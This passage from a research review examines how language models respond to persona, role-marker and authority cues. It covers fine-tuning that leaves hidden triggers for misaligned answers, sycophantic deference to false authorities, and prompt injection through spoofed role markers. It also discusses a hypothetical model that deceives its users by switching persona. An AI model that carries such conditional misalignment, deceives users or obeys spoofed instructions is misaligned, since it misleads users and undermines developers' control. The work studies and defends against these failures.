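In most experiments on cues, the cue is in the prompt when the model answers, so any effect could end with the conversation. Here the researchers used the same training responses with and without the frame, then removed the frame before testing the model, so the difference in behaviour must be in the weights. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

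The same reasoning could explain why an instruction to pretend worked so well in Slocum and colleagues' training chats. The instruction would account for the model's false claims without requiring them to be true.

### What happens when the frame returns?

An inoculated model may still misbehave if a prompt resembles the one it trained with. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on five sets of harmful advice, using the same "malicious, evil assistant" prompt for each. The finished models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. Part of that increase is presumably the models obeying the prompt.

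A harmless prompt sometimes has a similar effect, which obedience can't explain. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring back the misalignment in a model they had inoculated. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, the best predictor of such effects was how closely the network's activity just before its reply resembled its activity during training. For the 7B model, this resemblance had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misalignment, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the prompts' texts. They didn't test whether changing the activity changed the behaviour, so the activity may not be the cause.

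Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced the same pattern without an inoculation prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the road trip was changed to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversations. Misalignment stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but rose to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, which resembles the code data.

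Post-training can therefore create sensitivity to a cue as well as strengthen it. Before this fine-tuning, a request for a Python string probably would not have made GPT-4o malicious. The model learned to associate one kind of context with one kind of response because the training data paired them, much as it does in pretraining according to the statistical explanation. Good behaviour can also come to depend on a cue. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke in which a fixed training prompt made both wanted and unwanted traits depend on features of the prompt.

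Dubiński and colleagues infer that models learn "conditional personas". This is a problem for the idea that post-training refines a single Assistant. A defender of the persona selection model could reply that the Assistant is one character who behaves differently in different situations. But probably few writers have described a character who is generally helpful but malicious whenever the sea is mentioned. And if any pattern of behaviour counts as a persona, asking what sort of character would say something no longer helps very much in predicting what a model will do.

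### How complete is the persona account?

Chat models make some mistakes that are very unlike a person's, which is one reason to doubt that the account is complete. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, but began its answer by saying that it was incorrect, then apologised and reversed itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to portray a competent Assistant and failing, as an author who is wrong about water's boiling point might give the error to a character who ought to know better. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because humanlike behaviour is counted as support for it while any other behaviour can be explained as a failed portrayal.

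Another of their experiments provides better evidence that something is missing. They wrote a user's message that offered one of two tasks depending on a coin toss, and stopped the text just before the result. One task was among those Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers, and the other was harmful and among those it likes least. The model completed the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. The preference persisted across 50 versions of the test, while the base model typically gave each result a probability of about a half. Because the result was part of the user's message, post-training had changed more than the Assistant's lines. The Assistant's preferences may have affected the model's predictions about everything else, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. The experiment can't distinguish between these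 explanations.

Post-training might also teach a model when to change personas. Marks and colleagues imagine developers who train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray someone who lies, or it could learn to switch to a persona whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the system still deceives its users even though no persona lies, and someone who studied only the Assistant's character would miss the deception.

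Heavier reinforcement learning could weaken the account further. A network that starts from random weights can learn superhuman chess through reinforcement learning without seeing any human games, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a persona. Marks and colleagues expect training to keep reusing personas where a humanlike character can do the task, as in conversation. They are less confident that it will do so for unfamiliar work, such as interpreting industrial sensors or operating equipment in hundreds of factories. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but in their experience the persona selection model did not become a worse guide to behaviour.

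That is an informal judgement. The comparisons of base and chat models cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from families first released in 2023 or 2024, before that growth. They therefore can't show whether longer reinforcement learning strengthens deference to an expert, as ordinary post-training did in the Llama models, or replaces that deference with a habit of checking the answer.

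## Do formal role markers outweigh cues in the wording?

Post-training also teaches a model whose instructions to follow. If chat models relied on role markers, which users can't produce, claims of authority in a user's wording would matter much less.

### The intended order

Developers intend system messages to outrank user messages, and user messages to outrank text from tools. If the system message specifies English and the user asks for French, the model should answer in English. If a tool returns a web page, the model should use the information in it but not follow its instructions. OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, gives a developer's message precedence over a conflicting one from the user.

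A role marker is a token like any other, so any authority it has must come from training. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed such training in 2024. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) describes how they generated prompts with conflicting instructions and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the higher-ranked one. The model then did so more often and was better at resisting instructions planted in other text.

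Developers now train models to rank instructions by source in several ways. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to rank system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above the user's. Other researchers use reinforcement learning on conflicts that a program can check, or add a learned signal to every token that marks its source. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) uses preference training to teach a five-level order. Some of its test prompts contain no conflict, because a model that refused every lower-ranked request would otherwise look perfectly obedient. Others have no role markers, which shows how much a model can work out from the wording.

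The gains from training can be uneven. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on a benchmark of conflicting instructions. On conflicts over rules such as formatting, Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.8% without special training, 25.2% after instruction tuning on data about system prompts, and 64.9% after preference training as well. On safety-related conflicts, Qwen2.5 7B rose from 11.0% to 61.2% after the instruction tuning, then fell to 20.7% after the preference training.

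### Conflicts over formatting

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models prioritize system messages over user messages, using instructions that a program can easily check. They combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible formatting instructions. They wrote two versions of each combination, so that each instruction had priority once, for a total of 1,200 prompts. In one prompt, the system message asks for at least 10 sentences, while the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five.

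The six models, all from 2024, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. With only one formatting instruction in the prompt, they followed it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When instructions conflicted, each model obeyed the prioritised one, on average, between 9.6% and 45.8% of the time. Telling the model that it must always follow the system message's instruction helped in some cases, and brought GPT-4o's rate to 63.8% on short prompts.

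A model that ignored the role markers would obey the prioritised instruction in at most 50% of responses, because each instruction takes the system slot half the time, and in fewer if it sometimes satisfied neither. GPT-4o mini's 45.8% is close to that level. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, at about 10%, were far below it. They consistently favoured the user's instruction, or perhaps whichever instruction came last, since the user's message always followed the system message.

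All six models also tended to use lower case rather than capitals, and to give longer answers rather than ones with fewer than five sentences, regardless of who had asked for which. Geng and colleagues suggest that the tendency towards lower case arises because most pretraining text is in lower case. That seems plausible, and it means that which of two conflicting instructions a model follows depends partly on how common the requested output is.

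### Does pretraining explain why social cues work better?

In a later version of the paper, Geng and colleagues put both instructions in a single user message and attributed them to sources of different standing. They paired a chief executive with an intern, the journal *Nature* with a personal blog, and a large majority with a minority. The table shows how often three models followed the instruction from the source with higher standing.

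| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.1% | 34.2% | 38.1% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 61.5% |

Every social cue worked better than the system message. Geng and colleagues infer that models learn social hierarchies from the many examples in pretraining text, but learn the distinction between system and user only in post-training, and only weakly.

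The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it has no baseline without a social cue. The experiment varied both the order of the instructions and which one had the higher standing, so a model that ignored standing would again score up to 50%. Qwen's rise from 10.1% to 34.2% could simply mean that an instruction was at a disadvantage in the system slot and that moving it into the user's message fixed this. Only GPT-4o mini's results and Claude's 53.2% are above 50%. Order clearly had a large effect on Claude, whose 53.2% is the average of 75.6% in one order and 30.8% in the other.

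Zeng and colleagues provided some of the missing evidence by running the social versions on two Llama 3.1 models. On short prompts, the models followed the instruction with the higher standing 42% to 55% of the time. On longer prompts with more context, they did so 51% to 61% of the time, so standing had some effect. The same models followed the system message in less than 18% of conflicts when it contained no added emphasis.

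Even if these experiments showed a clear effect of standing, they couldn't show where the models learned it, because none of them tested a base model or changed any training text. Nguyen and colleagues found that base versions of two Llama models follow invented experts to some extent, so pretraining probably contributes. The models of 2024 may have had too little training on conflicts, which would explain the weakness of role markers more simply than their late introduction in training.

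Zeng examined whether Llama 3.1 8B handles formal role markers and social cues differently. Linear classifiers could predict from the network's activity which instruction the model would follow. The direction that predicted the outcome of conflicts between system and user was nearly unrelated to the directions for the three social cues, which resembled one another. This is consistent with the model having learned the two kinds of cue at different stages, but it doesn't establish that, because a network could also learn two separate signals at the same time.

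### How much do markers matter in newer models?

A fairer baseline comes from Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They gave eight models 41 pairs of conflicting instructions, either split between the system and user messages or together in one user message, and calculated

effect of the system slot = P(follows system instruction | split) − P(follows first instruction | both in user message)

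The effect was +0.45 for Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model from Google, and about +0.2 for gpt-oss-20b and a smaller Gemma 4. Two other Gemma models showed almost none. One of these, Gemma 3 27B, has no separate system role in its chat format, so the software adds the system text to the user's message. In three older models, Qwen2.5 7B and two Llama models, the effect was negative, between −0.15 and −0.29, which means an instruction worked less well in the system slot than at the start of the user's message.

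Wording still made a difference in models that followed the role marker. When the system message also included a sentence saying that its configuration was locked and took absolute priority, gpt-oss-20b followed the message 27 percentage points more often. The same sentence had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

However, this comparison changes two things at once, because splitting the instructions gives one of them a system marker and puts them in separate messages. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these effects using almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models, most tested with reasoning both on and off. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, counting only replies that followed one of them. When the instructions were in separate messages, the models followed the first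 only 23% to 63% of the time. Some of the negative effect in the Llama and Qwen models could therefore come from losing the advantage of being first in a message.

Laddha and colleagues also sent the same instruction, labeled in the text as the operator's policy, in either a real system message (a developer message for gpt-oss) or a user message. This is the most direct comparison of a role marker with words that make the same claim.

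In the Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 models, the policy did better with only a written label. Putting it first in a real system message lowered its success rate by 5 to 38 points, averaged over all task types. In gpt-oss, the real role marker raised success by 11 to 14 points on formatting tasks and by 19 to 26 points on tasks about the order of steps or refusing a restricted action. When the policy came last, the two gpt-oss models followed it in about 88% of conflicts if it had the real marker, compared with 54% and 63% if it had only the label.

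On tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, though, the real marker lowered the policy's success in every model, including gpt-oss. It did not lower success in any model on formatting tasks, which had no tools. The chat software also puts tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so they may have weakened the policy's effect.

The gpt-oss results suggest that training can make role markers count for more than an equivalent claim in the text. They can't prove it, because gpt-oss also differs from Qwen in its chat format and many other ways. The gpt-oss models also didn't always follow the developer's policy. When the policy came first and another instruction came later, the smaller model followed the policy 63% of the time and the larger model 76%. Those figures exclude replies that followed neither instruction, often because the model took no action. Counting all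 usable replies, the figures are 35% and 51%.

Broader tests show progress and large differences between models. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, with overall scores from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system message in 84.6% of conflicts with the user, but kept to the user's task in only 69.6% of conflicts with text from a tool. We can't measure progress since 2024 by comparing the 84.6% with the figures from *Control Illusion*, because the tasks and scoring differ. Still, the best current models clearly follow the order of priority most of the time.

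Even wording unrelated to rank can help a model obey the higher-ranked of two instructions. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, found that 12 of 13 models did so more often when the two instructions were in different languages. The average gain was only 3 points, but it was relatively larger in models that followed the hierarchy poorly. A change of language presumably makes the boundary between speakers clearer.

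### Does the network separate markers from style?

A model might follow a disguised instruction because it misidentifies who wrote it, or it might identify the writer correctly and follow the instruction anyway. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) introduces *role probes* to tell these cases apart. The probes estimate from a network's activity whose text it is processing.

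They took passages of ordinary web text and put each one, unchanged, under five different markers: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's private reasoning. They then fitted a linear classifier to the activations. For each token t with activation h, it gives a probability for each role, such as

reasoning score of t = P(reasoning | hₜ)

The passages were the same under every marker, so their style and content couldn't help the classifier. It could only learn how the marker itself changes the activations.

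Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b about gardening. They scored the model's reasoning once with the correct markers, once with no markers, and once with the whole conversation under user markers.

| Markers around the conversation | Average score of the reasoning text as reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| User | 85% |

With the correct markers, the user's text scored 3% as reasoning and the assistant's replies 5%, so the probe could distinguish real dialogue although it was trained only on web text. The second row is surprising because a probe that had learned only the effect of markers should have had little information to use once they were removed.

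Suppose a marker shifts the activations by a vector m and a style of writing shifts them by a vector s. The probe measures the activations along some direction w, and training on neutral text picks a w along which m is large. If the network kept style entirely separate, s would have no component along w, and text without markers would score near chance, which is 20% for five roles. It scored 83%, so a style typical of reasoning must shift the activations in much the same direction as a reasoning marker does. The third row suggests that this shift can also be larger than the one a user marker causes in another direction.

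Writing style and role markers seem to share one representation. We would expect this under the latent-variable account, since both are evidence about the same latent variable, z. Confusing the two has security consequences, because text from an untrusted source may gain the influence of text from a trusted one.

The pattern in the gardening conversation also held across 200 conversations with four models. When Ye and colleagues put users' messages under tool markers, the messages still scored 76% to 88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool text. They also found that text looks less like a system message the later it comes in the prompt, and that adding more system markers doesn't help. They offer this as a reason long system prompts become less effective.

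gpt-oss-20b must retain at least some information about the true role marker, since the success of the same written policy differed considerably depending on whether it came in a developer message or a user message. Ye and colleagues' conclusion that sounding like a role is indistinguishable to the model from having it is therefore too strong. Their probe shows that the two overlap along the directions it measures, but the network could record the true marker somewhere else.

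### Content and structure

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways for a model to track who said what. *Content-based* tracking relies on the style and meaning of a message, since short requests usually come from users and blocks of data from tools. *Structure-based* tracking relies on the tokens around the message. Its reliable version finds the most recent real marker and reads the role beside it, while a looser version also accepts ordinary text that looks like a marker.

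In their mathematical model of content-based tracking, each token x counts as evidence about the sender:

ℓ(x) = log( p(x | user) / p(x | tool) )

If a word is ten times as common in users' messages as in tool results, it contributes about +2.3. The network averages these values over nearby tokens, and a positive result suggests that the user wrote the text. The calculation is similar to the one in the knuckle example, but it identifies the sender instead of the kind of document.

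Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer with only two layers can carry out any of these methods, including the reliable one, so models have the capacity to identify the sender. But in ordinary training conversations, all the methods give the same answer, because users' messages sound like a user wrote them and also follow real user markers. Training therefore rewards a model equally for using either cue.

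Edelman and colleagues tested which cues current models use by showing them conversations and asking whether a given snippet came from a tool. In some conversations, the content suggested the wrong sender. In others, the content was random web text and only imitation markers were misleading. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong when the content was misleading but often wrong when the markers were, while misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than imitation markers did. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they don't give a fixed profile of either model.

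They also trained a small transformer in stages that imitate a chat model's training. Nine-tenths of its pretraining text had no markers, and the rest had ordinary text labels. After further training on conversations with real markers, it identified senders almost perfectly in normal conversations but went wrong when the content was misleading. In the last stage, half the conversations contained misleading content and the model had to respond according to the true sender. It learned to do so, but imitation markers now made it misidentify the sender, which they hadn't before. It had switched from relying on content to relying on the looser structural rule, which nothing in its training had penalised.

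A large model behaved in much the same way. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B to identify senders, one on misleading content and the other on imitation markers. The table shows how often each copy correctly identified the sender on examples that weren't in the training data.

| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
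| Normal conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other imitation markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training fixed the problem it targeted but had little or no effect on the other. This may help explain why priority training has made models more obedient on benchmarks without making role markers decisive. However, the experiment tested whether a model can identify who sent a message, and a model could do that and still follow the wrong instruction.

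Edelman and colleagues think future training data could solve the problems they tested, but warn that models might still rely on some cue the data didn't cover. They therefore suggest an outside check, in which the software that assembles a prompt compares its record of who sent each part with a role probe's reading and flags any disagreement. Their probes, trained on whole conversations filled with random tokens, detected confusion better than probes in the style of Ye and colleagues, which are trained on single messages.

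## What happens inside a model when a claim carries authority?

To find out how a model registers authority, and whether it uses what it registers, researchers adapt the method for finding persona vectors. They take prompts that make the same claim with high and low authority, and calculate the difference in average activations:

d = μ_high − μ_low

s = d / ‖d‖

Here ‖d‖ is the length of d, so s is a direction of length 1. Any consistent difference between the two sets of prompts affects s. If the high-authority prompts are also longer or more confident, s will reflect length and confidence as well.

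### Four ways to use a direction

Suppose two prompts are identical except that one credits a claim to a physician and the other credits it to a student. An activation h has the position z = s · h along the direction s. In this invented example, z is 6 for the physician and 2 for the student.

| Operation | Calculation | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | z = s · h | None, the positions stay at 6 and 2 |
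| Adding | h + αs | With α = 10, the student's 2 becomes 12 |
| Removing | h − zs | The physician's 6 becomes 0 |
| Exchanging | h_student + (z_physician − z_student)s | The student's 2 becomes 6 |

Reading the activity along the direction can show that the network represents authority, but the answer might not depend on that activity. Adding to the activity can show whether it can change the answer. However, adding 12 is far beyond anything the two prompts produce, so the model may respond in ways it otherwise never would.

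If removing the component along the direction s makes the model stop following the physician, then the physician's influence depends on something along s. But removal also deletes anything else that lies along s, and it sets the component to 0, a value that neither prompt produces.

Exchanging uses only positions that ordinary prompts produce and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model then gives the student's claim more weight and the physician's less, the natural difference between 2 and 6 must account for part of the physician's influence. Adding, removing and exchanging all need comparisons with unrelated directions, because almost any disturbance to a network can change some answers.

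### A verified source and a self-declared expert

Kumar and Chopra asked eight models two-choice trivia questions, with and without a note that credited the wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of the models, the note changed between 45% (GPT-5.4) and 88% (Grok 4.20) of the answers that had been right without it. It changed 0.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, although the scoring software couldn't extract an answer from nearly a quarter of that model's replies.

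A user who claimed to be a domain expert usually had less influence than a verified source. In gpt-oss-20b, the verified source raised the rate of wrong answers by 79 points and the user raised it by 21. The user's claim had almost no effect on GPT-5.4 or Grok 4.20. The difference between the two sources was small in Qwen3.5, and OLMo 2 responded about equally to both.

In all five open-weight models, a hedged note changed the fewest answers and the verified-source note changed the most. Gemma 4's rate of wrong answers rose from about 13% with the hedged note to 67% with the verified-source note. But the two notes differ in certainty as well as authority, because the hedged note said that an answer "might be" right and the verified-source note said that it was.

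*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) varied a note's source and its wording separately in one model. Crediting the note to a professor or the session's organiser, instead of another participant, raised the error rate by about 10 percentage points, or about 25 if the note also gave a reason. Assertive wording raised it by 16 points, or 27 with a reason. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), which tested models that judge the work of other AI agents, a note that named a source but made no claim had little effect, about the same as filler of the same length.

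To find an authority direction, Kumar and Chopra compared prompts without a note (N) with prompts in which the verified source endorsed the correct answer (C) or the wrong one (W):

d = (μ_C − μ_N) + (μ_W − μ_N)

Including both endorsements keeps the direction from representing only the wrong answer. But the baseline has no note, so the direction also captures the presence of an endorsement, as they acknowledge.

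Adding this direction to prompts that contained no note made four of the five open-weight models switch from the right answer to the wrong one on 16% to 59% of questions, at the strongest setting for each. Random directions changed the rate by no more than 2 percentage points. This is a little odd, because nothing in these prompts favours the wrong answer. Each question has only two options, so a model that becomes less able to use what it knows will also choose the wrong one more often, and some of the switches may reflect confusion rather than deference.

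Removing a direction gives clearer results. The researchers fitted one direction to the source's note and another to the user's claim, then removed each from both kinds of prompt. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often models gave the endorsed wrong answer.

| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from the source | Wrong answer from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
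| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| OLMo 2 | Source | −65.9 | −46.5 |
| OLMo 2 | User | −2.3 | 0.0 |

In Qwen3.5, gpt-oss-20b and OLMo 3.1, removing the source direction affected agreement with the source more than agreement with the user, and removing the user direction affected agreement with the user more. The separation is weaker in OLMo 3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user at least as much as removing the user direction did. As a control, the researchers removed the Assistant Axis, which changed the agreement rates by less than 3 points in these three models. But in OLMo 2, removing it cut agreement with the source by 70 points, as much as removing the source direction did, so the researchers draw no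 causal conclusion from that model.

These differences are surprising because the source and user directions point almost the same way, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.995. If two directions have a cosine similarity of c, removing one leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of a shift along the other. In gpt-oss-20b, where c is 0.995, removing the user direction leaves only about 10% of the average shift that the source's note causes, yet the model followed the source nearly as often as before. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the two directions share a large component, which represents that someone has endorsed an answer, and that the small remainder distinguishes a source from a user. They haven't tested these components separately. The prompts also differed in layout, with the source's note before the question and the user's claim after it.

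Another of their experiments avoids that problem. The researchers introduced the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user, then quoted the same claim in the same place in the prompt. They calculated the average difference between the source and user prompts in the activations over the claim, then removed the part that the two endorsements shared. Using this difference to shift activations in the source prompts towards the user closed 55% to 61% of the gap between how often models followed the source and how often they followed the user. The opposite shift made models follow the user more.

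The researchers fixed the layer and the strength in advance, then tested each model on 512 new questions. The share of the gap closed was nearly the same for three wordings, including one in which the user was also an expert. This is their best evidence that the network distinguishes between the speakers in a way that affects its answer.

Gemma 4 is a different kind of exception. The verified-source note changed 63% of its correct answers, and stronger wording moved its activations further along the authority direction. But removing the direction only lowered agreement with the wrong source from 58.7% to 55.8%, and adding it had no reliable effect. The direction may reflect an endorsement without controlling how the model responds to it. Even this is uncertain, because a classifier could barely detect from Gemma's activations whether a prompt contained the note.

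Removing the authority direction in Qwen3.5 reduced its agreement with wrong sources on trivia from 42.7% to 5.2%, but the researchers did not test whether the model could still benefit from a source that was right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) measured both effects with another method in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. When they reduced a small Gemma model's attention to a user's suggested answer, they removed 75% of the harm from wrong suggestions and 76% of the benefit from correct ones.

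### Definite claims and unverified rumours

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested whether models use the natural variation along an authority direction. One prompt read, "The grass is definitely purple." The prompt paired with it read, "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." Both then asked what colour the grass was, so the model had to choose between the colour in the prompt and the one it remembered.

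The direction was fitted to prompts in which the stated colour was correct. A model gives the same answer to those prompts whether it follows the text or its memory, so the direction can't just reflect whether the model has abandoned its remembered answer for the one in the text.

In Qwen2.5 7B, adding the direction to the rumour prompts raised the share of answers that followed the text from 14% to 76%. Subtracting it from the "definitely" prompts lowered the share from 90% to 6%. But these changes were three or four times as large as the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. The researchers therefore also exchanged the natural positions between matched prompts, at eight layers in turn, and calculated

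gap closed = [(rise for rumours) + (fall for definite claims)] / (original gap)

The exchange closed 68% of the gap in Qwen2.5 7B, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B. Exchanging positions along random directions closed almost none of it.

These percentages make the effect look about twice as large as it is, because the score adds two changes together. Suppose models follow definite claims 90% of the time and rumours 10% of the time. An exchange that brought both rates to 50% would score 100%. If the direction carried all of authority's influence, the exchange would swap the two rates and score 200%. So on average, each exchange transferred about 34% of the influence in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo. The rest must depend on activity that these exchanges didn't transfer.

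The evidence that the direction is specific to authority is also strongest in Qwen, where the direction had seven times the effect of the best control direction. The control directions matched the overall spread of the network's activations. In Llama, the effect was only 1.2 times that of the best control, and in OLMo the difference was marginal.

Using four directions per layer instead of one increased the effect, and each exchange in Qwen then carried 84% of the influence on questions about new objects. However, when the researchers shuffled the authority labels and fitted four directions again, the result was at least as good in 66 of 99 attempts. The extra directions may therefore have more to do with choosing between text and memory than with authority.

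A direction learned on the colour task worked poorly on a task about what objects are made of. The two tasks had no answers in common. The table shows how much of the gap the exchange closed in Qwen2.5 7B.

| Task tested | Directions from the same task | Directions from the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 74% | 21% |
| Materials | 57% | 9% |

The exchanged positions always came from the task under test. In a separate experiment, Shih and colleagues kept the materials directions but inserted positions from colour prompts, which closed 68% of the gap. The average positions for high and low authority worked about as well as those of individual prompts, so apparently little more than a "high" or "low" setting transferred from the colour prompts. The direction still had to come from the materials task.

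### Representing authority without using it

The researchers then tested facts about countries and states. With an ordinary prompt, high authority raised the share of answers that followed the text by 45 percentage points for countries and 49 for states. Adding redundant wording, which stated that each thing was itself and told the model to output each possible answer unchanged, reduced the increases to 12 and 7 points. Irrelevant padding had a similar effect.

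Although authority had lost most of its influence on the answers, a direction in the network fitted to one set of facts still distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly in the other set, at every layer. Someone who only read the direction would not have noticed the loss of influence.

Exchanging positions along this direction at any single layer changed behaviour by less than 4 points, even with the ordinary prompt. Single-layer exchanges were weak in the colour task too, so this result doesn't show that the network doesn't use the direction. Shih and colleagues haven't tried exchanging positions at several layers on the states and countries.

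Instructions can also reduce a source's influence. In *Brand-as-Memory*, steering reduced the effect of a news brand's reputation on a model's credibility ratings by 41%, and telling the model not to be biased reduced it by more than that. So the model could give more weight to an article's content, but by default it relied heavily on the brand.

### Is there one general authority signal?

Some of the evidence suggests that a direction found in one setting also works in others. The authority direction that Kumar and Chopra fitted to trivia also worked on questions about physical common sense, where removing it from Qwen3.5 cut agreement with wrong sources from 57.3% to 4.5%. Their source direction still had an effect when they moved the endorsement into a system message or a retrieved document, but the effect was smaller, at 20 to 31 points.

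The researchers also added the trivia direction throughout conversations in which a user kept insisting on something false. This raised the rate at which gpt-oss-20b gave in from 39% to 91%. The 91% figure may overstate the effect, because the steered model falls into repetitive loops in a conversation they reproduce. The effect also depended on the layer where they added the direction. In Qwen3.5, the same strength raised the rate from 45% to 63% at one layer and lowered it to 31% at another.

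Mammen and colleagues found a connection between titles and writing style. They had correct answers written in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, without naming either, and calculated the difference in activations between the two. Subtracting this difference from the models' activations made them less likely to follow a wrong answer from someone the prompt called an expert, and adding it made them rely more on less qualified people. The latent-variable account predicts this overlap, as well as the overlap between writing style and role markers found with role probes. But they compared the steered models only with unsteered ones, so another vector of the same size might also have made the models less responsive to the expert's endorsement.

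Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found no single activation direction that reproduced the effect of authority across questions. They gave three models medical questions with a wrong hint from someone at one of four levels, from first-year student to board-certified physician. The physician's hint cut accuracy from roughly 60% to between 15% and 34%, and hints from lower ranks had less effect. For each question, they calculated how the physician's hint changed the activation at the last token. When they added this change to the model's activation on the same question without a hint, it reproduced 63% to 82% of the answer switches the hint had caused. Adding the average change over all questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random vector.

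The choice of layer may explain much of this. They measured at the layer where the hinted answer overtakes the correct one, so the change for each question probably includes the letter the model is about to give. The change would then work well on that question, but the letter's contribution would cancel out in an average over hints for A, B, C and D. A prompt without a hint also contains no claim for extra authority to support.

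That can't be the whole explanation, because adding the average difference in activations between the physician and a first-year student also had almost no effect on prompts that did contain a student's hint. But this intervention changed only one late layer, and Shih and colleagues needed to change several.

In Joswin and colleagues' study, a classifier could identify the correct letter more than 90% of the time without the physician's hint, but only about 5% of the time on questions where the model had switched to the hinted letter. They also conclude that the hint erases the correct answer from the network. But a classifier that had learned to detect the letter the model was about to give would fail on those questions even if the network still held the correct answer. One of their examples suggests that the knowledge can remain. Gemma 2 worked out the correct values for a patient's urine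 test, then chose the physician's option, which contradicted them.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, had earlier found that a user's stated expertise, from beginner to advanced researcher, changed agreement by at most 4.4%. The activations for the different levels also largely overlapped, and Wang and colleagues concluded that models don't encode expertise. Joswin and colleagues reply that these users described their own expertise, had no professional rank, and often came from a field unrelated to the question. The overlap is also weak evidence, because Wang and colleagues measured it only in the few dimensions where the activations varied most, which would have hidden a smaller difference in another dimension.

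These results are consistent with models having a broad internal signal that someone has endorsed an answer, with smaller differences depending on who endorsed it and on the task. Nguyen and colleagues found some support for this when they estimated how much each part of a prompt contributed to a deferential answer. The expert's claim contributed more than the expert's credentials.

The poor transfer between colours and materials doesn't rule out a shared signal. Suppose authority moves the activations a distance Δ along a task's own direction, and the cosine between that direction and the one imported from the other task is c. Only cΔ of the movement lies along the imported direction, so swapping that part shifts the activations by c²Δ along the task's own direction. A cosine of 0.4 would leave 16% of the effect, close to the 9% out of 57% found for materials. The calculation is rough, because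 the figures for colours imply a cosine above 0.5. The trivia and common-sense questions were also more alike than colours and materials, because both offered two options and used the same kind of note.

### Why can't a direction show where the model learned it?

Suppose that swapping activation values along one direction transferred all of a physician's influence. This would show how the title affects the finished model, but not whether the direction formed during pretraining or post-training. Either could produce the same weights, so experiments on those weights alone can't determine which did.

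Joswin and colleagues say that the hierarchy of medical ranks "emerges from training". That must be true in some sense, since the prompts never ranked the titles, but their experiments can't show which stage of training or which text produced the hierarchy. Joswin and colleagues, Kumar and Chopra, and Shih and colleagues all looked inside chat models only.

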